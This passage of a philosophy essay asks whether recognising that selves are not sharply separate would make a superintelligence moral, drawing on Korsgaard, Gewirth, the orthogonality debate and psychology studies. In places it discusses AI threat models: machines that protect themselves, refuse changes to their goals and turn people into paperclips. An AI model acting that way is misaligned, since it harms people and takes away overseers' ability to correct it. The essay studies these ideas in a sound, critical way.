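- I will keep your weapon, because I want it.
- I will keep your weapon, because you have gone mad and may hurt someone.

Only the middle principle is bad. It shares its action with the last principle and its purpose with the first, so the problem must be how its action and purpose fit together.

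But Korsgaard admits that needing a law isn't enough to make an agent moral. Someone who always does what they want at the moment is following a law, and so is an egoist who considers their whole life. A law is moral only if it covers every rational being.

Which law an agent follows depends on its practical identity, a description under which it values itself and finds its life worth living. Most people have several such identities. The woman with the will may be a lawyer, a daughter and a friend, and each identity gives her reasons. We can say "A lawyer doesn't destroy a valid will" without adding that she *ought* not to, because the duty is part of the role. When people say "I couldn't live with myself if I did that", they mean that they would lose an identity they care about.

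The lawyer could give up any one of these identities, for example by becoming a baker, but if she gave up all of them, she would have no reason to do anything. She needs an identity because she is the kind of creature that has to reflect before it acts, not because she is a lawyer. Being that kind of creature is what Korsgaard means by her humanity. So if any of her roles matters to her, Korsgaard argues, she must also value the humanity that makes her need them.

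This step is questionable, because something might give our roles their value without being valuable itself, just as a king can make other people knights without being a knight. Korsgaard would answer that the lawyer can't think it matters whether she is loyal to her clients while thinking it doesn't matter whether creatures like her live up to any identity at all. This is plausible if the lawyer asks herself whether living up to an identity matters, but many people value their work and their families without ever asking that.

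### Reasons that others can give us

Even if the lawyer must value her own humanity, she might not have to value the nephew's. Korsgaard agrees that consistency alone doesn't require her to. It only requires her to admit that his humanity matters to *him* just as hers matters to her, which is what Nora said about the man and his tart. Korsgaard therefore denies that reasons are private.

Korsgaard bases her case on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument against a private language. Suppose someone has a sensation they can't describe to anyone and decides to call it "S". They say "S" whenever they feel like it. Nothing could count as using the word wrongly, so it has no meaning. A word can have meaning only if there are rules for using it that someone else could also learn and follow. Korsgaard thinks reasons are like this too, so if I can give myself a reason, I must be able to give you one in the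 same way.

She thinks we do this constantly. If I call your name in the street, you may keep walking, but you would now be ignoring me. If you are in a hurry, you will probably tell me so, which suggests you felt I had given you a reason to stop.

In another example, a student asks to see a teacher, who has a letter to finish and suggests three o'clock the next day. If reasons were private, each would have to consult their own reasons, announce the result and hope the two results matched. Korsgaard thinks it is more natural to say that they decide together when to meet.

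*The Reasons We Can Share* develops this into a theory of value. Korsgaard thinks morality is mainly about how people relate to one another, rather than what they should bring about, and that values come from people sharing one another's ends. Each person's happiness is good for that person, but nobody enjoys the total, so she doubts that the total has any value of its own. On this view, Petersen's machine would be wrong to settle a valley's future by adding up the goals of villagers and frogs, and should instead look for a decision that each of them could accept.

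The analogy with language supports less than Korsgaard needs. Wittgenstein's argument shows at most that it must be *possible* to explain our reasons to others. Suppose two people are bidding for a painting, and one explains that her mother painted it. The other fully understands why she wants it. He may feel some pressure to stop bidding, but he could understand her just as well without feeling any.

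Korsgaard expects an egoist to say that such pressure is only a fact about human psychology. She answers with Nagel's argument from resentment. She adds that when a victim asks how we would like it, we admit that the victim is someone merely by hearing the question as words rather than noise. But an egoist who feels no resentment could also admit that the victim is someone, and a machine might never have felt resentment.

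Korsgaard extends her argument to animals. She thinks pain is an animal's way of perceiving a threat to itself, and that we learn from its cries that there is a reason to change its condition. This would protect many creatures that can't argue for themselves. But Wittgenstein's argument gives this extension little support, because a dog's howl doesn't follow learned rules.

### What any agent needs

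The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to reach morality from agency without claiming that reasons are public. In outline, his argument goes like this:

1. I act for some purpose.
2. So I regard that purpose as good.
3. Whatever my purpose is, I need freedom and well-being to achieve it.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must claim a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere.
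6. I make this claim because I am an agent with purposes, so I must accept that every other agent has the same right.

The conclusion is Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires agents to respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being as well as their own. A superintelligence that followed it might not love anyone, but it wouldn't kill people to pursue its own goals.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains why step 6 seems to follow. If being an agent justifies my claim, it justifies every other agent's claim too. The move from step 4 to step 5 is more doubtful. To win a race, a runner needs her rivals to be slower, but she needn't think that they *ought* to be. Gewirth would say that freedom is different because an agent needs it for everything she does, so accepting that others may take it away would mean accepting the loss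 of something she regards as necessary. But an egoist can refuse to accept the loss, and fight to keep her freedom, without believing that her enemies have any reason to leave her alone.

Step 3 also looks weaker for machines than for people. A woman who wants to open a bakery can't do it if someone locks her up. But a paperclip maximiser with a thousand copies doesn't need any particular copy to be free or well, as long as something keeps making clips. It could pursue its purpose without regarding its own freedom and well-being as necessary, so it might never make a claim that it had to extend to others.

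Beyleveld (2012), one of Gewirth's main defenders, acknowledges in *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights* that Gewirth's claim has met "widespread scepticism". Beyleveld also wrote a book answering objections.

### Checking the argument by computer

Philosophers disagreed about whether Gewirth's conclusion follows, so a computer check was useful. In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) translated the argument into Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that accepts a conclusion only if every step follows by the rules of logic. An ordinary laptop can check their whole proof in under a second.

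The check shows that if the premises are true, every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. A search program also found a model, with one individual and two possible situations, in which all the premises hold, so they don't contradict one another, though they could still be false. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they aren't trying to defend Gewirth's theory.

To make the proof work, they had to add several premises that Gewirth hadn't stated:

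| Added premise | How someone could object |
|---|---|
| If something is necessarily good from an agent's point of view, it ought to happen, provided that it can | An egoist could say that the agent ought to pursue it, but that nobody else need care |
| If something ought to happen, it ought to be possible | This seems fairly harmless |
| Something is impossible in the actual circumstances exactly when someone is interfering with it | An avalanche can ruin someone's well-being when nobody is interfering |

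The premise about goodness matters most. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller present it as an obligation seen from the agent's perspective, but the "ought" in their formula isn't attached to any particular agent. The premise goes from "my freedom is necessarily good for me" to "it ought to be the case that I am free". Once an egoist accepts this, little more is needed to conclude that others ought not to interfere, which is what the egoist denied at step 5. We can use the computer's proof to see clearly where the disagreement is, but not to decide who is right.

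The mathematical linguist András Kornai wants to use Gewirth's argument to make AI safe. He thinks no physical barrier could contain a very capable machine, so any guarantee of safety would have to be mathematical. He claims only that Gewirth's principle could prevent some of the worst outcomes that the orthogonality thesis allows, not that such a machine would do good.

Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, argue that human values may fade from a machine as it develops, while its ability to reason can only improve, so they would rather base safety on reasoning. They propose experimenting with machines in a closed environment where the only outside tool is a theorem prover. They describe much of this as a research plan and don't claim to know how to make a machine's conclusions govern its drives. Kornai compares this problem to that of someone who knows they shouldn't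 have a slice of cheesecake but eats it anyway.

Better reasoning will lead a machine to Gewirth's principle only if the machine accepts the premises. A theorem prover that starts with all of them will derive the principle, but without the premise about goodness it can reason flawlessly and never do so. In *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations* (2025), Kornai suggests that an AI would submit to the principle by declaring that it sets its own goals. But an egoist could declare the same thing without accepting that anyone else has rights.

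### A tyrant, a gangster and a shmagent

Gibbard's coherent Caligula, who wants as much suffering as possible, is a problem for Korsgaard as well as Petersen. He can will his principle as a law for everyone, as long as he accepts that other people should make him suffer too. Unlike an ordinary sadist, a thoroughly coherent one would accept this.

Korsgaard's best reply is that Caligula must value his own humanity in order to act, and that his victims have humanity too. In her view, when they beg him to stop, they give him a reason, which he ignores. But he does understand their pleas, because he relies on them to know how much his victims are suffering. If he can understand an objection and treat it as encouragement, then understanding what someone says doesn't make him share their reasons. Korsgaard can still call him irrational, but that irrationality wouldn't make his plans less effective.

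The philosopher G. A. Cohen, replying to Korsgaard in the same book, imagines a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. The Mafioso is sometimes tempted to spare a man he is supposed to kill, but then he reminds himself who he is, and he couldn't live with himself if he backed out. His practical identity seems to oblige him to commit murder in the same way that the lawyer's obliges her to respect the will.

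Korsgaard accepts that the Mafioso's obligation is real in a sense. But she thinks reflection has its own rule, which is to keep going until we reach an answer that leaves nothing further to ask. If he asked why it matters for him to be strong and honourable, he would find that it depends on the value of his humanity. This would commit him to valuing everyone's humanity, and he would have to leave the Mafia.

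This reply is stronger for a superintelligence than for a gangster, because a superintelligence might well keep reflecting for longer. But it depends on the rest of Korsgaard's argument working. If the Mafioso can value his own humanity without valuing anyone else's, he can reflect as far as possible and still do what he had planned.

A more general objection applies to both Korsgaard and Gewirth, who are constitutivists. They think certain norms bind every agent because following them is part of being an agent. Similarly, a house with holes in its roof is a bad house because keeping out the weather is part of what makes something a house.

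In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), the philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone should care about meeting such a standard. Someone who has put up four walls and no roof can say they never wanted a house. Similarly, someone could say they would be happy to be a *shmagent* instead of an agent. A shmagent is very like an agent but lacks the aim that is supposed to make agents moral.

Luca Ferrero and others reply that we can't give up agency the way we can give up building houses. Anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already looking for reasons, and so is acting as an agent. Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game doesn't give us a reason to play it well. If a guard forces a prisoner to play cards, the rules determine what counts as winning, but the prisoner may have no reason to try to win.

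Ferrero's reply has some force when applied to people, since most of us do ask for reasons. But a machine could predict what people will do, design paperclip factories and defend itself without ever asking whether it had a reason to. That might make it a shmagent, but it would be just as dangerous to people.

### Why Petersen takes another route

Petersen cites Gibbard's Caligula as the reason for not relying on Korsgaard's view. Petersen therefore adds the belief that there is no sharp line between one agent and another, rather than trying to show that coherence is enough by itself.

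Petersen avoids having to defend Korsgaard's theory of agency, but also gives up her claim that reasons are public, which would help with step 5. If that claim is true, the fisherman's reasons are reasons for the machine too, however separate the two are. Otherwise, the machine can decide that there is no sharp line between itself and the fisherman and still have no reason to care what he wants.

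## Whether recognition would change what the agent wants

An egoist wants pleasure for itself, so it needs some way of telling which pleasures are its own. If it concludes that no sharp line separates one agent from another, that conclusion bears on its goal. The same conclusion may not bear on the goal of a paperclip maximiser, which wants paperclips wherever they are and whoever makes them.

### Taking "my" out of a goal

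Suppose three machines each decide that the difference between themselves and others is too shallow to matter, and so remove any mention of themselves from their goals:

| Original goal | Goal without any mention of the agent |
|---|---|
| As much pleasure as possible for me | As much pleasure as possible |
| As many paperclips as possible that I made | As many paperclips as possible |
| As many paperclips as possible | As many paperclips as possible |

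Removing "my" from the first machine's goal gives it a reason to spare the fisherman a toothache. The second machine becomes willing to leave the work to other factories, but this doesn't protect the fisherman if those factories would use him as raw material. The third machine's goal had no "my" in it, so it stays the same.

The interest-based argument therefore works only if the agent's goal refers to itself and would be good for other people with that reference removed. Most human egoists meet both conditions, because what they want for themselves, such as comfort and freedom from pain, is also what other people want, but a superintelligence might meet neither.

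A paperclip maximiser could look selfish because it would defend itself and gather resources, but it would do so to make more paperclips. Bostrom explains that even an agent that places no final value on its own survival will usually have an instrumental reason to survive, since it can do more for its goal if it is still around. Persuading such an agent that there is nothing special about itself would not remove that reason, so it would still protect itself.

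Petersen's goal-based argument avoids part of this objection, because it applies to any machine that is still working out what its goal is, selfish or not. But once the machine has settled on "any clip counts", or its designers have decided this for it, it is in the position of the third machine in the table. Recognising the blurred boundary could then change its goal only if some other kind of reflection could too.

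### Can any goal go with great intelligence?

Bostrom thinks we easily overestimate how much other minds would have in common with ours. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the range of minds that could exist. He borrows another example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the old science fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist apparently thought of her as simply attractive, and didn't consider whether a giant insect would be attracted to her.

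Someone who expects a superintelligence to be drawn to kindness may be making the same mistake. A moral realist, who believes some things are good whatever anyone thinks of them, will reply that goodness isn't like attractiveness. So the comparison is a useful warning, but it can't settle whether every intelligent mind would care about the same things.

The orthogonality thesis is easiest to defend if Hume was right that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire. But Bostrom argues that it could be true even if Hume was wrong:

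- A belief might motivate an agent, but a stronger desire might outweigh it.
- An agent might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
- A machine might be so alien that it has nothing like our beliefs and desires, yet still pursue a goal very effectively.

He adds that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, a brilliant planner could lack some faculty that full understanding requires. Similarly, a tone-deaf person can learn all the physics of sound and still not hear what is wrong with a bad singer.

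A stronger desire may outweigh the agent's concern for others, which is a particular problem for convergence. A machine could accept that it isn't sharply separate from the fisherman, feel some concern for him as a result, and still turn him into paperclips because it wants paperclips more.

Armstrong begins his defence by noting that scientists' characters have ranged from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton. This is fairly weak evidence about superintelligence, since the cleverest scientist is only a little cleverer than other people. His main argument starts with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that gets as much reward as possible from its surroundings. No real computer could run AIXI, but in theory it would work with any reward signal.

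A hypothetical designer with AIXI's powers, whose only goal is to count grains of sand, could use its intelligence to design the best sand-counter that could exist in our world. If it would succeed, then a highly intelligent sand-counter is possible, even though its designer could not exist.

Armstrong argues that anyone who denies this must say that there is a goal for which no such design could work. They must also say that a human society with huge resources and a million years to work on it would fail to build an efficient agent with that goal. To give the society a reason to try, he suggests imagining a powerful being that threatens to destroy everyone unless they produce the design, and promises never to run it.

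This is a good argument that such an agent could exist. It is less clear that the agent could think critically about its goal and still keep it, because AIXI cannot revise its reward. Imagining that the threatened society counts the sand itself doesn't help either, since its members would count to stay alive and not because they thought sand was worth counting.

The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that Armstrong argues only against the overly strong claim that *all* superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals. His argument doesn't show how most of the machines people actually build would behave. Armstrong himself warns designers only that high intelligence isn't enough to guarantee good goals, so they will have to work on the goals as well.

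### Would a general intelligence question its goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for fearing superintelligence uses "intelligence" in two senses. The case has two premises:

1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they wouldn't be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

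They think "intelligence" has to mean general intelligence like ours, only greater, in the first premise, and skill at achieving a goal someone else has set in the second. They accept both premises when read this way, but the conclusion that AI could wipe us out doesn't follow, because the premises use "intelligence" in different senses.

To become dangerous, a machine that plays Go has to look beyond the board and notice that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it would win more often if everyone else were dead. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think beyond the game would stop there. It might also notice that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They think it is arbitrary to expect the first kind of thought but not the second.

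They consider four ways in which it might happen, and find all of them implausible because people do reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the results. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, takes the four in turn:

| What the machine might be like | Häggström's reply |
|---|---|
| It can't reflect on its goals | Impossible, because a superintelligence can think about anything that we can |
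| It can reflect on them but wouldn't | It would often reflect on its instrumental goals, but how often it would reflect on its final goal is an open question |
| It would reflect on its final goal but never revise it | Nearly right, apart from some special situations |
| It would revise its goal but not act on the new one | Impossible, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve |

Most of the disagreement is about whether the agent would revise its goals. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Häggström thinks it would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, because it still wants paperclips, and so would nearly always keep the goal it has.

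In one of his exceptions, a more powerful AI kidnaps the machine and orders it to start caring about ecosystems. If the machine refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip the kidnapper comes across. If the machine agrees, the kidnapper will maintain a heap of a hundred million billion paperclips, the size of Sweden's highest mountain. The machine agrees and rewrites its goal. The new goal is better, but the machine adopted it for the sake of paperclips, not because it had discovered that ecosystems matter.

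Häggström also denies that the line between the Go machine's thoughts is arbitrary. A superintelligence could certainly consider whether killing everyone would be bad, but it might not conclude that it was. Similarly, a very intelligent agent can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese but is unlikely to decide that it is. If the machine uses "bad" to mean "likely to reduce my wins at Go", it will correctly conclude that killing everyone isn't bad.

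Müller and Cannon don't list the thought "There is no sharp line between me and my opponent". If Parfit is right, this is true, so a superintelligence would probably come to believe it. The belief might help the machine decide how to divide its work among its copies. But it doesn't imply anything about whether the opponent's death would be bad, in the machine's sense of the word or in ours.

Müller and Cannon's own examples suggest why stepping back might not be enough. They compare a foot soldier, who follows orders, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They also describe an adult who lets a small child win at chess so that they can both enjoy the game. This is closer to ethics, but the adult already cared about the child. In both examples, someone sets aside one goal for another that they already have, but the Go machine has no other goal.

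Häggström's position has a weakness too. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't come to see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must always have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier", not simply to make paperclips. He later acknowledged that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what he was defending.

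People are the best evidence that reflection can change goals. Häggström thinks we change ours partly because we don't know clearly what we want, so we try different ways of living until one suits us. If he is right, reflection would have much more effect on agents that are unsure of their goals, the kind Petersen's argument is about, than on a machine that knew exactly what it wanted.

Even Müller and Cannon think that an AI with only the narrower kind of intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

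### Knowing what is right without wanting to do it

Dung thinks a machine's ability to reason about ethics is irrelevant to the orthogonality thesis, which is about goals. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any human while caring only about paperclips, just as a scholar can know every detail of Jewish dietary law without following it.

Since people do sometimes change their final goals, Dung needs to explain why a superintelligence wouldn't. Dung suggests, among other things, that its desire for paperclips would be like our basic drives for food and oxygen, which we never reason our way out of. Even hunger strikers still feel hunger, and they can override it because they care about something else more. A machine with only one drive would have no other desire that could override it.

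Another way to get from knowledge to action is motivational internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be morally required necessarily has some motivation to do it. Externalists think that someone could make the judgment and feel no motivation. If internalism is true, and if there are objective moral truths that a superintelligence would know, then it seems that the superintelligence would have to be motivated to act morally. Dung takes this argument from an earlier paper by Häggström, who calls its combined assumptions the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

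Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. Dung reports the answers of the metaethicists, who specialise in questions like whether moral truths exist:

| View | Metaethicists who accept or lean towards it |
|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.35% |
| Moral anti-realism | 25.88% |
| Internalism | 41.18% |
| Externalism | 44.80% |

Philosophers in general are just as divided. According to PhilPapers' *Moral motivation*, 41.01% of the 1,429 philosophers who responded favoured internalism and 39.33% favoured externalism.

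The argument needs both realism and internalism. If metaethicists' answers to the two questions were unrelated, about 27% of them would hold both views (0.6535 × 0.4118). Dung points out that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower. It can't be much below 7%, because the shares holding each view add up to about 107%. These figures are a poor basis for assuming that moral knowledge would make a machine behave well, though philosophers could all be wrong.

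Many internalists claim only that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a paperclip maximiser might be neither. Some also allow that other desires can override the motivation.

Dung argues that even strong internalism wouldn't protect us. A professor of moral philosophy might always give excellent moral advice but never feel the slightest urge to follow it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, only that the professor sincerely judges anything to be wrong. They think the professor must either be using the word "wrong" without really meaning it or lack the concept.

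So internalism restricts what we can call a moral judgment, and doesn't predict how anyone will behave. If we only call people vegetarians when they eat no meat, then no vegetarian eats meat, but this definition doesn't change how much meat anyone eats. In the same way, if a superintelligence told us that killing was wrong and then turned us all into paperclips, a strong internalist could say that it hadn't made a genuine moral judgment, but Dung remarks that this "is not comforting".

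An internalist could answer that a machine with no genuine moral judgments would be missing some knowledge, and so wouldn't be superintelligent. But the machine might still predict perfectly which acts people would call wrong, and explain why. It would lack the motivation to act on those judgments, but it wouldn't need that motivation to outwit us.

Internalism is also limited here because it applies only to moral judgments. "No sharp line separates me from the fisherman" is a claim about what agents are, and even a strong internalist can accept that someone might believe it and feel no motivation. For internalism to apply, the machine would first have to conclude that it *ought* to treat the fisherman differently, and the lack of a sharp line doesn't establish that by itself.

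### Learning facts and values together

According to Dung, an objector needs to show that an agent must have certain final goals to have or learn certain abilities. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, comes closest to showing this. Railton asks whether machines could reliably notice the ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. For example, someone with this ability who sees a child crying in a shop would notice that the child is lost and go over to help.

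Railton suggests that ethical sensitivity may develop from the same root as the ability to respond properly to evidence. He supports this with studies of psychopaths, who have some cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If the two share a root, engineers might be unable to remove a capable machine's ethical sensitivity without badly damaging the rest of its intelligence.

*Review Essay* (2025) explains that Railton wants AI to learn morality as people traditionally thought babies did, by noticing how others respond and adapting in ways they would approve of. It suggests that the way developers train machine learning models may already follow this advice.

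This is a more promising way to make machines decent than hoping they will be moved by an argument about selves. But when abilities develop together, one can later persist without the other. A con artist has to notice trust, shame and loneliness at least as accurately as a good friend does, and probably learned to do so in much the same way. The evidence about psychopaths also comes from human brains, and a machine might become competent in a different way.

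Dung points to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to get as much reward as it can. Engineers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward. Some game-playing systems, for example, have learned to collect points by skillfully going round in circles forever. Dung allows that we don't yet know whether such a wide range of rewards could also produce the general competence of a superintelligence. If only a few kinds of reward could, great intelligence might come with some restrictions on goals.

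Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further than Railton and argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. They learn to predict text that people wrote, so they pick up people's values along with their knowledge. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will probably answer with something like "morally wrong". Heylighen thinks that even a model that had discovered how to make paperclips out of living tissue would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because the idea is so alien to what it has learned.

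"No chance" is too strong. People have also written murderers' confessions and war propaganda, and a model that predicts these well must have learned how cruel people think. A model can learn many people's values from text, but something else has to determine which of them guide its actions. Further training can do that, and Dung notes that developers of commercial language models use reinforcement learning after the first stage of training.

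Heylighen also argues that a machine with a single overriding goal could never be very intelligent, because it would have to consider too much. To remove every obstacle to paperclip production, it would have to think about hurricanes, rust, termites, nesting birds and endless other things. People avoid this because their many values direct their attention to what is relevant. But a machine could learn what is relevant without valuing it for its own sake. AlphaZero's only goal is to win, and it has learned which moves are worth considering without examining every possible game. This shows that a single goal needn't force an agent to consider everything, though it doesn't prove that a paperclip maximiser could do the same, because the world is far more complicated than chess.

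If Railton or Heylighen is right, a machine would acquire some concern for people while learning about the world, without first having to doubt the boundary between itself and others. That doubt might still be useful later, because a machine that already cared about some people could extend its concern to the rest.

### If there are moral truths to discover

Moral realists can offer a more direct route. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares morality with mathematics, where a human, an alien and an AI will all get the same result if their proofs are correct. If moral truths are like this, Sekatskaya thinks there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will come to agree about them.

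A moral realist could add that a superintelligence would have to know a great deal of mathematics, even though nobody can see or touch a number. It would be odd if it could master that abstract subject but remain hopeless at ethics.

But while a mathematician can usually show which step in a mistaken proof doesn't follow, Gibbard's coherent Caligula, who wants as much suffering as possible, needn't have made any mistake of that kind. The realist can reply that good reasoning includes seeing that some things aren't worth pursuing, as most of us see that it is silly to be indifferent to pain on Tuesdays. We would still need a reason to think that a machine superb at prediction and planning would also reason well in that sense.

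A free agent might also know perfectly well what it ought to do and choose something else. Sekatskaya stresses that we can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, and that this is why it makes sense to blame people.

Sekatskaya therefore asks why an AI that had acquired a friendly moral sense would keep it. Nearly everyone would refuse, even if offered a reward, to take a pill that would make them stop caring about babies and perhaps start to enjoy killing them. Sekatskaya thinks an AI could refuse to delete its moral sense for similar reasons, provided it really identified with those values and humans treated it as an agent with rights.

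An agent that cares about others has reason to refuse a change that would make it stop caring, so we shouldn't assume that a superintelligence would automatically abandon whatever decency it had. But the same reasoning applies to an agent with bad values. A paperclip maximiser would refuse a pill that made it care about babies, because it would then make fewer paperclips. We therefore have reason to expect agents to keep the values they identify with, and to worry about which values those will be.

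Sekatskaya suggests that something like evolution could give AIs good values even if moral realism is false. Any social species probably needs a rule against killing members of its own group, so AIs might arrive at similar rules independently. Sekatskaya accepts that this depends on cooperation remaining useful to the AIs. Such rules would therefore do little to protect the fisherman, who has nothing to offer a superintelligence.

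Häggström points out that we might not survive even if the realists are right about everything and the machine does whatever morality requires. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that if pleasure were the only thing that mattered morally, the machine would have strong reason to turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are probably a very inefficient arrangement. Bostrom proposes a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way and the machine converts the other hundred billion galaxies.

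A machine that gave no weight to the boundary between persons might see little wrong with replacing us. The fisherman would lose his life, but total pleasure would rise, and the machine would no longer think it mattered much that the pleasure belonged to somebody else. Rawls made a similar complaint about utilitarianism. In this case, taking the boundary more seriously would make the machine safer.

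### The agents that recognition could move

Häggström reports Armstrong's suggestion that machines, as they reflect, might settle on one of a moderate number of goals, depending on where each machine started. By contrast, the orthogonality thesis implies that a machine could settle on almost any goal, and the Moral Realism Tall Order implies that every machine will eventually settle on the same one. If Armstrong's suggestion is right, recognising that the boundary between their own interests and others' is blurred could change the goals of only some machines.

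Recognising that there is no sharp line between itself and others could change what an egoist wants if it favours itself *because* it thinks it is deeply separate from everyone else. Suppose a machine thinks all suffering is worth preventing, but puts its own first because it is a separate individual. If it stops believing in that separateness, it loses its reason for putting itself first and still has a reason to prevent others' suffering. It wouldn't respond this way if it had a built-in preference for whatever was continuous with it, or if it had never thought anyone else's suffering was worth preventing.

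Recognition might also change what a machine wants if it already cares about some people, such as its designers or users, and is still working out how far its concern should reach. If it had been leaving others out because it thought of them as sharply separate from the people it cared about, it would lose that reason. This is probably the most favourable case for Petersen, because this machine, unlike one that knows it wants only paperclips, has a goal that is still open and some reason to consult other people about it.

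## Whether people who doubt the self behave better

After Parfit stopped believing in a deep self, he noticed that he cared more about other people. Psychologists have looked for the same change in larger groups. They have measured what people say they believe about the self, how connected they feel to their own future or to other people, and how they act. A change in belief need not change feelings or behavior. A woman could agree with all of *Reasons and Persons*, feel no closer to the strangers on her train, and leave her bag on the only free seat.

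### Giving away next year's money

In *Selfless giving*, Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols (2013) tested whether people who expect to change more over time give more to others. In their first experiment, 125 adults recruited online had a one-in-four chance of winning $6, and each decided in advance how much of it to give to the charity Save the Children. If they won, half the participants would get the money in a week and the other half in a year. All of them also rated how much their personality, values and goals would stay the same over the next year.

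Among people who would have to wait a year for the money, those who expected to change more gave more. The correlation was weak (−0.26, where −1 would be a perfect relationship). It did not appear among those who would get the money in a week, which makes sense if few people expect to become someone different that soon.

Generous people might happen to expect more change, so the second experiment tried to alter what 155 people believed. One group read that research shows people's characteristics change a great deal, and the other read that they stay stable. The first group also had to think about giving ten reasons why their own identity would stay the same, which is hard enough to raise doubts, while the second had to think about giving only two. The first group gave more of the money due next year, but no more of the money due next week. A third experiment, with 140 Columbia University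 students, got the same result using only the reading passages.

This is good evidence that doubts about the self can make people more generous, because the experimenters caused the doubts. The sums were small, though, and nobody had to hand over money they already had.

The students also made 32 choices between money tomorrow and money in a year, such as $260 tomorrow or $312 later. Those who had read that people change chose the later payment about 18 times on average, compared with about 22 times for the others. Bartels and colleagues think these students became less patient and more generous because they cared less about their future selves.

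Suppose someone can save some money for herself next year or give it to a hungry child. She gives her own good next year a weight of 10 and the child's good a weight of 6, so she keeps the money. If she then decides that she will be a very different person next year, and lowers the weight of her own good to 4, she gives the money away, even though she cares about the child no more than before. If she had given the child's good no weight, she would have had no reason to give the child anything.

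Bartels and colleagues say their prediction applies only to people who already want to help others. They cite a 2012 study by Hal Hershfield and others, in which people who felt more connected to their future selves behaved less unethically. Someone who cares little about next year may have less reason to worry about getting caught.

In a fourth experiment, people listed the ten people closest to them, leaving out partners and children. They then divided an imaginary $155 between someone on the list now and themselves in the future. When they felt more connected to the other person than to their future self, they gave that person $10 to $20 more than they kept, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Bartels worked. Only 68 of the 199 participants gave usable answers in both parts of the study. The result fits the idea that people care less about those they feel less connected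 to. Concern of that kind would do little for the fisherman, who wouldn't be among anyone's ten closest people.

### Monks who keep the medicine

In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) found that Tibetan monastics feared death more than other people did and were less willing to give up part of their own lives for a stranger. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and if a short passage can make people more generous, years of Buddhist training might be expected to do much more.

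They compared monastics in India with several other groups, including Americans, Hindus from around Varanasi and lay Tibetans. Between 519 and 1,585 people answered each question.

| | Americans | Hindus | Lay Tibetans | Tibetan monastics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectedness to future self (0 to 100) | 78.7 | 56.8 | 49.0 | 6.1 |
| Belief in an unchanging core self (1 to 7) | 5.5 | 5.4 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
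| Fear of the self's destruction (1 to 7) | 3.1 to 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Would keep the medicine whatever the stranger gained | 26% to 31% | 34% | Not asked | 72% |

Where the table gives a range for Americans, one figure is for Christians and the other is for people with no religion. The monastics stood out only in their fear of losing the self, since their overall fear of death was no higher than that of most other groups.

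For the last question, participants imagined that they had six months to live and a single dose of medicine that would give them another six. They could take it or give it to a stranger with the same disease. They made this choice repeatedly as the stranger's gain rose from a month or less to more than five years. Most of the monastics kept the medicine every time.

The extra months would not begin for half a year, and by their own ratings, the monastics would have very little in common with the person who lived through them. If a weak connection to one's future were enough to make someone generous, the monastics should have found it easy to be generous here.

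Nichols and colleagues note that the choice was imaginary, and that the monastics may have been more honest than everyone else about what they would do, or may have thought a monastic's life would do more good than a random stranger's. The researchers didn't ask lay Tibetans the medicine question, so it is hard to tell whether the difference came from monastic training or from something else about Tibetan life in exile.

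The researchers' explanation is that the monastics sincerely deny the self but still feel that they have one. Remembering an event makes it seem like something that happened to *you*, whatever your philosophy. The researchers cite Milarepa, whose life story is the most famous in Tibetan literature. In it he describes finding his mother's bones in a heap of rags. He was plainly overcome with grief, rather than observing a series of mental events.

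Buddhist philosophers have long held, similarly, that argument can remove a philosophical belief in the self, but that only prolonged meditation can remove the instinctive sense of having one. None of the monastics in the study were long-term meditators, so the study doesn't show whether meditation would have made them more generous, but it gives us reason to doubt that accepting an argument is enough. Of the 60 monastics who answered a question about coping with death, 95% said they took comfort in the thought that no self lasts through time, yet the monastics were more afraid of losing the self than any other group in the study.

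### Feeling at one with everyone

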